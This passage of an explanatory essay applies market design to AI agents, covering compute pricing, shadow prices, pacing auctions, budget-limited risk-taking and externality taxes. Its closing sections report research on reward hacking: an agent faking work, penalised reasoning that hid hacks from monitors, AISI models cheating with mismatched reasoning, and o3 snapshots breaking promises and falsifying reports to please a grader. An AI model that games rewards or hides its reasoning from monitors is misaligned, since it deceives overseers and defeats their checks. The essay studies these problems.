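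If there is only one resource and credits have no other use, equal budgets produce equal shares. Equal budgets are more useful when people want different things. Suppose 100 daytime hours and 100 night-time hours are for sale, and Ana's and Ben's assistants each have 100 credits to spend. Ana values $d$ daytime and $n$ night-time hours at $3\ln d + \ln n$, and Ben values them at $\ln d + 3\ln n$. The clearing price is 1 credit per hour for both kinds. Ana gets 75 daytime and 25 night-time hours, and Ben gets the reverse. Each could have bought the other's bundle but prefers their own, and both are better off than with 50 hours of each kind.

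Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a more capable assistant may bid more cleverly or do more with the same resources. People without assistants need some other way to have their preferences counted. Someone could also invent extra users to collect more credits, so the currency's issuer might have to check that each account belongs to a different person, for example by scanning irises.

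Tomašev and colleagues call a set of digital markets where AI agents trade with one another a *sandbox economy*. Someone may design such an economy, or it may emerge by accident as companies deploy agents. The more easily events inside it affect the human economy, the more *permeable* it is. Unless people change course, they expect a highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident. They worry that it could spread a crisis like the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices.

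A completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because its agents could do nothing for people outside it. A separate currency could provide partial protection if regulators controlled how agents exchanged it for ordinary money. But no single company can decide how open the whole economy is, since every other company can make its own connections to the outside.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest *mission economies*, which would reward agents for progress towards a public goal such as slowing climate change. Critics of mission-based policy in human societies say it can oversimplify problems, favour particular industries and harm other goals. Agents might also find ways to collect the rewards without advancing the mission, as agent E did by faking work. The whole scheme is a proposal that Tomašev and colleagues did not build or simulate.

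### Pricing tokens and routing requests

AI companies generally charge by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. Siqi Zhu argues in *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Designed as Marginal Token Allocators* that a flat rate per token undercharges for requests that delay other users. For example, a request with a very long prompt takes up memory that others need. Zhu would charge each request for the delay it causes other users, which is an externality.

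Prices can also help match requests with models. In Siqi Zhu's example, a cheap model succeeds 70% of the time and costs 1, while an advanced model succeeds 90% of the time and costs 5. A user who can choose between them at these prices does better with the cheap model on a task worth 10, for an expected gain of 6 instead of 4, and with the advanced model on a task worth 100, for an expected gain of 85 instead of 69. The user's choice reveals how much the task matters, which a router that assigns models automatically would have to estimate.

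In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026) apply the same idea to speed. They calculate that a seller offering two speeds at different prices would earn 26-66% more profit than one offering only the best single speed. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes existing batch discounts and priority classes as approximating congestion pricing.

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo et al., 2026) uses a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction to assign requests to language-model agents. The auction takes into account which agents have already processed part of a conversation and can reuse that work. In simulations, it reduced average costs by 35% and made responses up to 2.9 times faster than the alternatives. The paper assumes that the agents are honest about their costs, so only the clients have private information. This assumption avoids the difficulty that Myerson and Satterthwaite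 identified, but it may not be realistic when independent companies own the agents.

### Selling computation that isn't worth its cost

Sellers may have a reason to use too much computing power. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that can charge users for having a model do more work on an answer. In one example, users value each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. A provider can achieve 70% accuracy for $0.25 or 90% for $1, and it charges users 25% more than its costs.

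| Provider 1's choice | Value of answer | Cost | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less computation | $1.40 | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| More computation | $1.80 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The only other provider can offer the user a gain of at most about $0.38, so Provider 1 wins the customer with either amount of computation. It chooses the larger amount because that quadruples its profit, although the extra computation costs $0.75 and makes the answer only $0.40 more valuable. In experiments with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-based models, such choices made the market up to 19% inefficient.

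Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality. The provider that offers the user the most value wins, and the user pays a price that leaves them as well off as the second-best offer would have. In the example, the rival could offer the user a gain of at most $0.50 without making a loss. Provider 1 could therefore charge $0.90 for less computation and earn $0.65, or charge $1.30 for more and earn $0.30. It would choose less computation, which maximises the total gain.

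The user would gain $0.50, slightly less than the $0.55 they get now, so only the provider would benefit in this case. The auction also needs a reliable way to check quality. Otherwise, a provider could win by promising accuracy that it doesn't deliver.

### Markets that people already use

Most prices for AI computation don't yet respond to hourly changes in demand. Quanyan Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, found that on one large service for choosing among models, the median price for work that could wait was half the standard price at the end of October 2026. Priority service typically cost twice the standard price. These ratios stay the same however busy the processors are, and providers handle excess demand with queues and usage limits.

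Quanyan Zhu proposes a spot price for work that can wait, which would rise when spare capacity is scarce. For a provider with no competitors and a linear demand curve, the most profitable spot price is halfway between the standard price and the cost of serving the extra work. If the standard price is 1 and idle processors make this cost almost zero, the spot price is about 0.5, which matches today's discount. If congestion raises the cost to 0.5, the spot price should rise to 0.75, while a seller in a competitive market would charge only the 0.5 cost.

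In a simulated week with 512 processors and three models, changing prices and moving processors between models raised the provider's profit by 7.4%, compared with 2.7% from price changes alone. When demand for one model suddenly doubled, higher spot prices did not help its most urgent users, because the model needed more processors. Buyers of delayed work also benefited overall, although their average wait rose from 11 to 15 minutes.

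Cloud companies have more experience with changing prices. Amazon began renting out idle machines at varying prices in 2009. According to Quanyan Zhu, researchers later found that an open market had not always set the early prices, and Amazon eventually replaced bidding with smoother price changes. CME Group (2026) announced plans in August for futures contracts based on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, pending regulatory review. Such contracts let companies protect themselves against price changes, but don't determine which AI system uses a processor.

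Google has also tried using a market to divide computing power among its AI researchers. According to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), researchers at Google Brain each received credits to buy chips at prices that changed with demand. Some pooled their credits or used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023, and company priorities now largely determine who gets computing power. Researchers still have a shared pool, but it shrinks when Google trains a large model, and in 2024 one training run halted some projects for about three months.

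In all these markets, the buyers were people and companies. Google's managers also had to decide how many credits each researcher received, so they still set some of the priorities themselves. An operator who gives AI systems budgets will likewise have to decide how much each system gets.

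## Should scarcity reach an agent as a price, a limit or a value of its own?

An operator with scarce computing power can charge an AI agent for each unit it uses (an external price), forbid it to use more than a fixed amount (a limit), or train it to prefer using less (an internal value). The operator can change an external price quickly without changing the agent's aims, but changing an internal value usually means retraining the agent, because the value is one of those aims.

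When the operator knows exactly what the computation is worth, it doesn't matter whether she uses a price, a limit or an internal value. Suppose $x$ units of computation produce a benefit of $40\sqrt{x}$, and 100 units are available. At a price of 2 per unit, the agent maximises $40\sqrt{x} - 2x$ and uses 100 units. Under a limit of 100, it also uses 100. With an internal weight of 2 on each unit, it maximises the same expression as under the price and uses 100 again, but without paying anyone.

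### Deriving the shadow price

The figure of 2 is the *shadow price* of computation, meaning how much more the agent could achieve with one more unit. To derive it, replace the limit with a charge of $\lambda$ per unit:

$$L(x, \lambda) = 40\sqrt{x} + \lambda(100 - x).$$

The agent increases $x$ until the benefit of another unit, $20/\sqrt{x}$, falls to $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 2$, it stops at 100 units. One more unit would add about 2, raising the total benefit from 400 to about 402. If the agent had no use for more than 80 units, the limit would not restrict it and the shadow price would be zero.

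The same number can divide a budget among several uses. Suppose a second task yields $30\sqrt{y}$ from $y$ units, and the two tasks share the 100. The best split is 64 and 36, because another unit is then worth 2.5 to either task. *ZEBRA* (2026) uses this principle to divide a budget among the phases of a job that several language-model agents carry out. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) uses it to divide a budget of tokens among questions, raising the price when the total is over budget and lowering it when tokens are left over. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a rising price takes computation away from the easiest questions first, because they lose the least accuracy. In these systems the price is only a step in a controller's calculation, so agents don't pay it and have no reason to lie about it.

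### Six situations

The choice starts to matter when conditions change in a way the operator didn't plan for. The table shows how many units the agent uses in each situation. The agent takes the market price as given, and that price adjusts until the agent buys everything on sale.

| Situation | Fixed price of 2 | Market price | Limit of 100 per agent | Internal weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
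| Original task | 100 | 100, at a price of 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Benefit doubles to $80\sqrt{x}$ | 400 | 100, at a price of 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Agent finds 300 unmetered units | 300 | 400, at a price of 1 | 400 | 100 |
| Credits become half as valuable to the agent | 400 | 100, at a price of 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent splits the task among four copies | 100 | 100, at a price of 2 | 400 | 100 |
| Operator now has 400 units | 100 | 400, at a price of 1 | 100 | 100 |

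When the benefit doubles, the fixed price and the internal weight both fail because they were right only for the old benefit. The market price works because supply is limited to 100 units and the price rises until the agent wants no more than that.

The unmetered units might be on someone else's machines, which the agent has no permission to use. Prices and limits apply only to what the operator can measure, so the agent uses the unmetered units as well as, or instead of, its own. The internal weight still works because it applies to computation from any source. But it gives the agent no reason to prefer the operator's machines, so the agent might take all 100 units from machines it has no permission to use. To prevent that, the agent would also have to care about permission. Internal values have a similar advantage for harms that have no market, such as broken vases. But they protect against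 unmetered use only if training has produced them and the agent recognises that what it is using is computation.

If the agent becomes rich and each credit is worth half as much to it, it responds to a price of 2 as it once did to a price of 1. The market price still keeps total use at 100 but can give too much of the computation to the richer agent. Suppose Ada's and Ben's agents share 100 units, each with a benefit of $40\sqrt{x}$, and credits are worth half as much to Ada's agent as to Ben's. Ada's agent buys 80 units and Ben's buys 20, for a total benefit of 537. An equal split would have produced 566. If both agents were equally rich but Ada's had a benefit of $80\sqrt{x}$, the market would again split the units 80 to 20, but this would now be the best split, with a total benefit of 894 compared with 849 for an equal one.

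People may pay more for a good because they need it more or because they have more money, and a market doesn't distinguish between the two. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, asked which of the two does more to get a good to the neediest people. He found that prices work better when needs vary widely and incomes are fairly equal, while rationing works better when needs are similar and incomes are unequal.

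An agent can get around a per-agent limit by copying itself, because four copies have four allowances. Copying doesn't get around a price or a weight, since both apply to every unit, whichever copy uses it. If the copies took on four separate tasks, each worth $40\sqrt{x}$, the fixed price and the internal weight would also let them use 400 units in total. A market would raise the price to 4 and give each copy 25 units. The operator could instead set one limit for all the copies, but she would have to know which agents belong together. This is Conitzer's problem of where one agent ends and the next begins.

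*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) studies language-model agents that create further agents. The whole family of agents shares one budget for computation and another for risk, and the paper proves that a suitable price for each resource can guide the agents' separate decisions. When choosing an action, an agent must also count the expected value of the descendants it will create. The proof assumes that the family tends to die out, as it would if each agent created an average of 0.5 new agents.

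In the last row of the table, the agent has moved to a setting where computation is plentiful. An agent with an internal weight on computation keeps that weight after the move, so it leaves 300 units idle, at a loss of 400 in benefit. The fixed price and the limit cause the same waste, but the operator can quickly correct either one. On a new task, memory or electricity might be scarce instead, and a weight on computation would not protect either.

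The table leaves out an agent large enough to move the market price. Such an agent gains by understating its needs, as the 100-hour example in the previous section showed. Under a fixed price, a limit or an internal weight, it has no market price to push down. But if the operator bases next month's limit on this month's use, the agent has a reason to waste computation now. The same problem arises with an internal weight if the agent expects its behaviour to affect how the operator retrains it.

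### Prices and quantities under uncertainty

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator who is unsure of the facts should set a price or a quantity. He argued that choosing the right price takes the same information as choosing the right quantity, although many economists preferred prices partly because they thought prices required less. If the regulator makes a mistake, a fixed price may lead producers to make the wrong amount, while a fixed quantity guarantees an amount that may cost far more than it is worth.

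In Weitzman's model, a firm produces an amount $q$ of something useful, such as clean air, at a cost of $C(q)$ and with a benefit to society of $B(q)$. The regulator's estimate of the cost of one more unit has an error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the curves are roughly quadratic near the target, the expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\,C''^2}\,\big(B'' + C''\big).$$

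$C''$ is positive and measures how quickly the cost of another unit rises, while $B''$ is negative and measures how quickly its benefit falls. A price is better if this cost rises faster than this benefit falls, and a quantity is better if the benefit falls faster. Uncertainty about the benefit affects the comparison only if it is correlated with uncertainty about the cost.

For an AI agent, $q$ can be the computation it leaves for others, and the cost of leaving a unit is what the agent could have done with it. Suppose another unit is worth 2 to the agent when it has 100, and that this value falls by 0.01 with each further unit, roughly as in the original example. An unforeseen event then raises or lowers the value by 0.5, with equal probability. At a fixed price of 2, the agent will use 150 units or 50.

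This flexibility is useful if every unit the agent takes costs other users 2, and the price then does better than a limit of 100 by 12.5 on average. If the agent is instead competing with urgent jobs, so that the 100th unit costs others 2 and each further unit costs 0.05 more than the one before, the limit does better by 50.

The extreme case is a resource that others need in an exact amount. Weitzman's example was a factory that runs short of a specialised ball bearing. Everything that needs the bearing has to wait, so the loss is much larger than the value of the missing bearings. A training run that can't start until all its processors are free has a similar problem. Weitzman thought prices could be disastrous far more often than quantities. He also noted that companies hardly ever used prices to divide resources internally, and that Ford and General Motors had tried it and given up. Google's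 later internal markets show that it can work, at least for a time.

The case for prices is stronger when there are many independent agents. Suppose ten agents normally use 10 units each, and each has an independent surprise of plus or minus 0.5. At a fixed price, the agents with urgent work use more and the others use less, so their changes partly cancel out. Even when the cost to others rises steeply, the price is better than fixed limits by 6.25. If all ten agents have the same surprise, they act like one large agent, and limits are again better by 50. Ten copies of one AI model working on similar tasks may well be closer to the second case.

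*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the rule to several regulators whose decisions affect one another. If their uncertainties are independent, each should still compare its own two slopes. The rule matters only while an instruction stays fixed. If an operator can adjust the price continually and agents respond at once, it makes little difference whether she chooses a price or a limit.

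### Limits that no fixed penalty can enforce

In the original example, each unit is worth less than the one before, so a price can stop the agent at any chosen point. Suppose instead that every unit is worth exactly 2, up to 1,000 units. At a price of 1.99 the agent takes all 1,000, and at 2.01 it takes none. The correct shadow price is 2, but at that price the agent is indifferent to how many units it takes, so it might take 100 or any other amount up to 1,000.

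*UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models when some errors are worse than others, has a mild form of this problem. It gives a system a budget for refusing questions it could have answered, and proves that the budget is equivalent to a fixed penalty for each such refusal. But to use up the budget exactly, the system may have to choose at random between answering and refusing.

The problem can be worse for an agent that makes a series of decisions. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, developers often turn a requirement into a reward or penalty with a fixed weight. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple task for which no fixed weights work.

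A robot moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. One solution is to toss a coin at every step, which splits its time equally among the three places. Now suppose the designer gives the robot 1 point per step at the base, $\lambda_1$ in the first region and $\lambda_2$ in the second.

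| Weights | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time |
| $\lambda_1$ above 1 and above $\lambda_2$ | Stays in the first region forever |
| $\lambda_2$ above 1 and above $\lambda_1$ | Stays in the second region forever |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything, because every step earns the same |

In the first case, only half of the time is left for two regions that should each get a third. If the weights are equal and above 1, the robot still gains nothing by leaving whichever region it is in. The right behaviour is optimal only when both weights are 1, but every other behaviour is then optimal too.

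The remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the robot works. If $c_i$ is the required share of time in region $i$ and $s_i$ is the share in the latest period, the update is

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(c_i - s_i)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The weight on a neglected region rises until the robot goes there, then falls again. It works as a memory of how much time the robot still owes. During training, the robot learns the best behaviour for many different weights, so it can switch as soon as they change.

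Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the robot's long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. Its performance on the main goal is also close to the best possible, and smaller adjustments bring it closer. In a simulation, an agent had to watch four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. It met all four requirements in all 100 runs.

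However, the adjustments can never stop. At any moment the robot is following a rule that would break a requirement if the robot kept following it, and the requirements are met on average only because the robot keeps switching rules. The weights act more like an external price than an internal value, because they change while what the robot has learned stays the same.

The guarantee also covers only averages. An agent that used 200 processors on half of all days and none on the others would meet an average limit of 100, but a data centre with only 100 processors could not run it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method for limits that must always hold. The agent tracks its remaining allowance, and its reward becomes minus infinity once it has used more than it was allowed.

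### How a budget becomes a multiplier

Online advertising already combines a limit, a price and something like an internal weight. An advertiser tells a platform how much each chance to show an ad is worth and sets a total budget. Software bids in thousands of auctions on the advertiser's behalf. If it always bid the full value, it might spend the whole budget in the first hour and miss better opportunities later. Many platforms therefore multiply all of an advertiser's bids by the same number between 0 and 1, a practice they call *pacing*.

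*Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when every bidder does this. Bidder $i$, with multiplier $\alpha_i$, bids $\alpha_i v_{ij}$ for an item $j$ that it values at $v_{ij}$. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid, and tied bidders can share an item. In a *pacing equilibrium*, no bidder spends more than its budget, and any bidder with a multiplier below 1 spends its whole budget.

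Suppose bidder A values an item at 10 but has a budget of only 2, while bidder B values it at 3 and has plenty of money. If A bid 10, its budget would buy a fifth of the item. In equilibrium, A's multiplier is 0.3, so it bids 3 and ties with B. The price is 3, A's budget buys two thirds of the item, and B gets the rest. If A bid any less, B would win the whole item and A would have money left over, so A's multiplier would be lower than its budget requires.

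A's multiplier also gives the shadow price of its budget. One more unit of money would buy A another third of the item, worth 3.33 to A, which is 1 divided by its multiplier of 0.3. If the item's value to A doubled to 20, the multiplier would fall to 0.15 and A would still get two thirds. The multiplier adjusts to keep A within its budget, whereas a fixed internal weight would have let A's demand grow.

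Conitzer and colleagues prove that a pacing equilibrium always exists and that its multipliers are unique. Given any two sets of multipliers that keep everyone within budget, each bidder can be assigned the higher of its two. Each bidder then bids as it did under one of the original sets, against rivals who bid at least as much as they did there. It therefore wins no more than before, if ties are split suitably, and stays within its budget. Repeating this step leads to a highest possible set of multipliers, which is the only equilibrium. This set also brings in the most revenue of any that respects the budgets. Ties may allow several ways of dividing the items, but the prices and each bidder's payoff are the same in all of them.

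Second-price auctions lack these guarantees, even though honest bidding is the best strategy when a single item is for sale. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017) shows that pacing in these auctions can have several equilibria with very different revenues, and that a small change to one budget can have a large effect.

A unique equilibrium can still favour the wrong bidder. If B's budget were 0.5, the price would be 2.5, A would get 80% of the item and the total value would be 8.6. When B's budget rises to 1 but its need for the item stays the same, A gets only two thirds and the total value falls to about 7.7.

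Bidders may also gain by misreporting. A bidder whose budget doesn't constrain it has a multiplier of 1, so it has the usual first-price incentive to understate its value. In simulations by Conitzer and colleagues, the possible gain from misreporting disappeared as the number of competitors grew. Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms*, stress that first-price pacing describes a market equilibrium and not each bidder's best strategy, which would generally involve more complicated bid shading. A developer who controls all the bidding software can impose pacing anyway, but independent owners might not accept it.

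Afiouni and Kroer also consider platforms that sell more than one thing at a time, such as shared network capacity. A unique equilibrium still exists if the platform chooses the allocation with the highest total of paced bids, charges each buyer its bid, and can divide what it sells smoothly enough. Under other rules that meet certain conditions, buyers can get close to an equilibrium by adjusting their multipliers according to what they have spent, without knowing anything else about the market. This adjustment resembles the one that kept the robot moving between its regions.

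### Agents that stop when their resources run out

A limit can also change how an agent treats risk. In the markets described earlier, agents that go bankrupt disappear, and many AI systems stop when they run out of money, time or tokens. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent that can run out of resources in this way may take more or less risk than its principal would want.

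In this model, rewards increase an agent's budget and losses reduce it. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and can earn nothing more. The agent therefore can't lose more than it has, although its principal may have to bear the rest of the loss.

The main example is an assistant whose budget is the user's remaining goodwill. It can ask the user for more detail, or give a moderately or extremely detailed answer.

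| Action | Possible results | True average | Average as the agent sees it, with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The principal would choose the moderate answer, but the agent chooses the extreme one because it can lose only 10 whether the user is mildly annoyed or furious. With one round left, it will make this choice whenever its budget is below 50.

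Penalising the worst result more heavily does nothing. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the agent would still lose only 10. Rewarding the agent more for satisfying users would make matters worse, because the extreme answer satisfies them slightly more often. A principal who can reward only results, not actions, would have to make asking for more detail worth more than 9. That works because asking leads to a result that the extreme answer never produces. If no action has results separate from those of the harmful action, Jarne Ornia and colleagues can't guarantee that any change to the rewards will work.

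An agent with a low budget and many rounds left makes the opposite mistake. It chooses safe actions with poor results because it has so much future reward to lose. The assistant, for example, keeps asking for more detail until it has built up some goodwill. With a large enough budget, the agent chooses whatever is best on average. A principal can therefore reduce the problem by giving the agent more resources than the task should need, but the limit then does less to control what the agent uses.

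Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave language models a gambling problem. Each model started with $1 and could choose a silver coin, which always paid $1, or a golden coin, which was equally likely to win or lose $10. The game ended if the money ran out. With three rounds to play, starting with gold gives an expected final balance of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver. The reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all chose gold, while two models without extended reasoning chose silver. With ten rounds, all five models chose silver. The reasoning models also chose silver with three rounds when the researchers told them to answer quickly. The researchers presented the experiment as an illustration rather than a statistical test. The results suggest that better reasoning can make the problem worse, because a model has to work out that its losses are capped before it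 can exploit the cap.

Agents may also misjudge how close they are to the limit. *BAGEN* (2026) found that language-model agents systematically underestimated how much of a budget they would need, and that their first estimates often didn't match later ones. Such an agent may start a task that it doesn't have enough budget to finish.

### Can agents share a price without sharing values?

One advantage of prices, regardless of how well they control any single agent, is that agents with completely different aims can respond to the same price without anyone having to decide whose aims matter more. Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, makes this idea part of a general theory of agents with limited resources, in which value is relative to an agent's goal and price is the one number that agents with different goals have in common.

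In the theory, an agent's value is $\sum_i k_i \ln e_i$, where $e_i$ is the amount of the resource it devotes to purpose $i$ and $k_i$ is how much that purpose matters to it. If the weights $k_i$ add up to $K$ and the agent has $E$ units in total, its shadow price is $K/E$. Suppose two agents have 50 units each, and their weights add up to 60 and 40. Their shadow prices are 1.2 and 0.8, so the second agent gives units to the first until the first has 60, the second has 40, and both shadow prices are 1.

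Equalising shadow prices relies more on comparing the agents' values than Qian suggests. If the first agent doubled all its weights, its priorities would be the same, and it would still divide any given budget in the same way. But its shadow price would double, and equalising the two prices would now give it 75 units instead of 60. The comparison makes sense only if both agents measure their weights in something they can exchange, such as credits, and the result then depends on how many credits each has.

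Qian tested several predictions and reported those that failed. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the combined growth of a group of agents could not exceed the information they jointly had about the world. A reviewer found a counterexample in which two agents both foresee every toss of a coin, and each bets all its own money at even odds. Both double their money on every toss, so each grows by one bit and together they grow by two, although a toss contains only one bit of information. The corrected limit applies only to agents that pool their money and act as one.

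Another test used a price to decide which language model should answer each question. With a budget for tokens, the method only tied with rules that an engineer had tuned by hand. With a budget for computing power, it beat a router that ignored how much each model used, but never beat an engineer who took that into account. Qian concluded that pricing can derive good routing rules from general principles but doesn't improve on them.

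The theory also has a formula for how far a population's average goal will drift from the one its designers intended. The drift should be larger when the agents' goals vary more and when the environment rewards the wrong goals more strongly, and smaller when the designers correct the agents more forcefully. Qian tried to test this in 72 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, but the agents' goals never stayed varied enough for the formula to apply, so Qian now presents the formula only as mathematics. In some of these runs, reducing the reward for the wrong goal brought every population back to the intended goal, while stronger correction had no effect. Qian had not planned this comparison and treats it as exploratory.

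## Can prices and penalties replace good values?

If changing the rewards could always correct agents' goals, as it did in some of Qian's runs, designers might not need to give AI systems good values. Human institutions offer some support for this idea. Shoppers can buy bread without checking the baker's character, as long as the law punishes fraud and price-fixing. Courts don't need exceptionally virtuous judges either, because good salaries, concern for reputation and the risk of prosecution make bribes unattractive. Agarwal and colleagues' work on solvers and auditors applies the same idea to AI.

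Critics reply that incentives need a trusted way to check outcomes. A developer who has one can reward good results and has little need to ask about a system's character. Without one, she has to rely on the system to behave well when nobody can check. Whether it does depends on what it learned in training and how far that learning carries over to new situations.

Values and incentives can also share the work. Suppose an agent gains $g$ by misbehaving, faces an audit with probability $q$, and loses $d$ if an audit catches it. Let $v$ be how much the agent itself minds misbehaving. It misbehaves if

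$$g > qd + v.$$

With the gain of 2 and penalty of 8 from the solver-auditor example, an agent with no scruples needs an audit rate of at least 25%. If $v$ is 1, a rate of 12.5% is enough, and if $v$ is above 2, the agent needs no audits. Where audits are impossible, only $v$ can deter the agent.

### Taxing harm to outsiders

Even honest trade can hurt people who have no part in it. The standard economic remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges whoever causes a harm for the amount of the damage. Suppose an AI agent collects data for its user from a small public website. The first five batches of requests are worth 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 to the user, in that order. Each batch slows the site down, which costs its owner 4.

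| Tax per batch | Batches | Value to user | Harm to owner | Value minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The best tax is 4, because the agent then runs only the batches that are worth more than the harm they do. The agent has to care only about the tax, not about the website's owner.

In practice, regulators struggle to work out the damage. Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, use fishing as their example. Each boat keeps its own catch, but every boat suffers when the stock shrinks. In their model, if $x$ fish remain after the harvest, the next season starts with

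$$x\,e^{g(1-x/S)}$$

fish, where $S$ is the natural size of the stock and $g$ here is its growth rate. Suppose $S$ is 100 and $g$ is 1. When 50 fish remain, catching one more lowers next season's stock by about 0.8. When only 10 remain, it lowers the stock by about 2.2. The right tax therefore depends on how many fish are in the sea, and it changes every season.

Danassis and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning agent to set prices in a simulated market where the fishing boats were also learning. When fish were scarce, the agent's prices sustained the stock much better than ordinary market prices did, with little loss on other objectives. However, the designers still had to choose how much weight the agent gave to sustainability, fairness and the welfare of buyers and sellers.

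### When the penalty falls on the evidence

A tax, like a price for computing power, applies only to what the regulator can measure. In the website example, suppose the agent can disguise a batch as ordinary visitors at a cost of 1.5. Under a tax of 4, it runs four batches and disguises them all. These are worth 24 to the user but cost 6 to disguise and do 16 of harm, leaving a net value of 2. This is worse than having no tax, even though the regulator now records no harm. A higher tax would change nothing, because the agent isn't paying it.

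Something similar happened in a training run at Google. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut its developers didn't intend. In this run, Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

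Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run, which was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the model's thoughts were no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

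If hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent hacks grew from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Google now avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, which keeps the reasoning useful as evidence. A developer who finds a shortcut there can still change the task that rewarded it.

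Other penalties may have a similar effect. Researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, told models not to exploit flaws in a coding environment, then trained them with rewards they could earn by exploiting those flaws. One comparison was between a model trained with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its original behaviour, and a model trained without one. Both learned to cheat. The model trained without the penalty reasoned openly about cheating, while the reasoning of the model trained with it no longer matched what it did. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be chance.

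A model's written reasoning may become less informative even without such penalties. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

### Do outside rewards become inner aims?

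A model rewarded for honesty might come to value honesty, as its developer hopes, or it might learn to value whatever earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The two models behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of OpenAI's leaders. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leaders preferred another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If each copy wrote in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preferences.

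They first tried documents about the grader alone, but a model might then assume that users wanted the same thing. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and choose the answer that looked best. To check the method, they trained separate versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, although the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

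Højmark and colleagues then tested four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader. When the conflict in the documents was between users and OpenAI's leaders, or between either of them and an invented European law, the results changed much less during training.

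Another test, this one of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as preferring the opposite. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

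The results partly support using incentives. The late snapshot was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty was rewarded. It also responded to rewards it had only read about, as the theory of Bergemann and colleagues requires.

But the late snapshot's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. Such a model has nothing to aim for without a grader, and a poor grader will lead it to produce work that only looks right. It might also want approval only to achieve something else, such as avoiding retraining, and would then have no reason to behave once supervision ends. The experiment can't distinguish that motive from a desire for approval itself.

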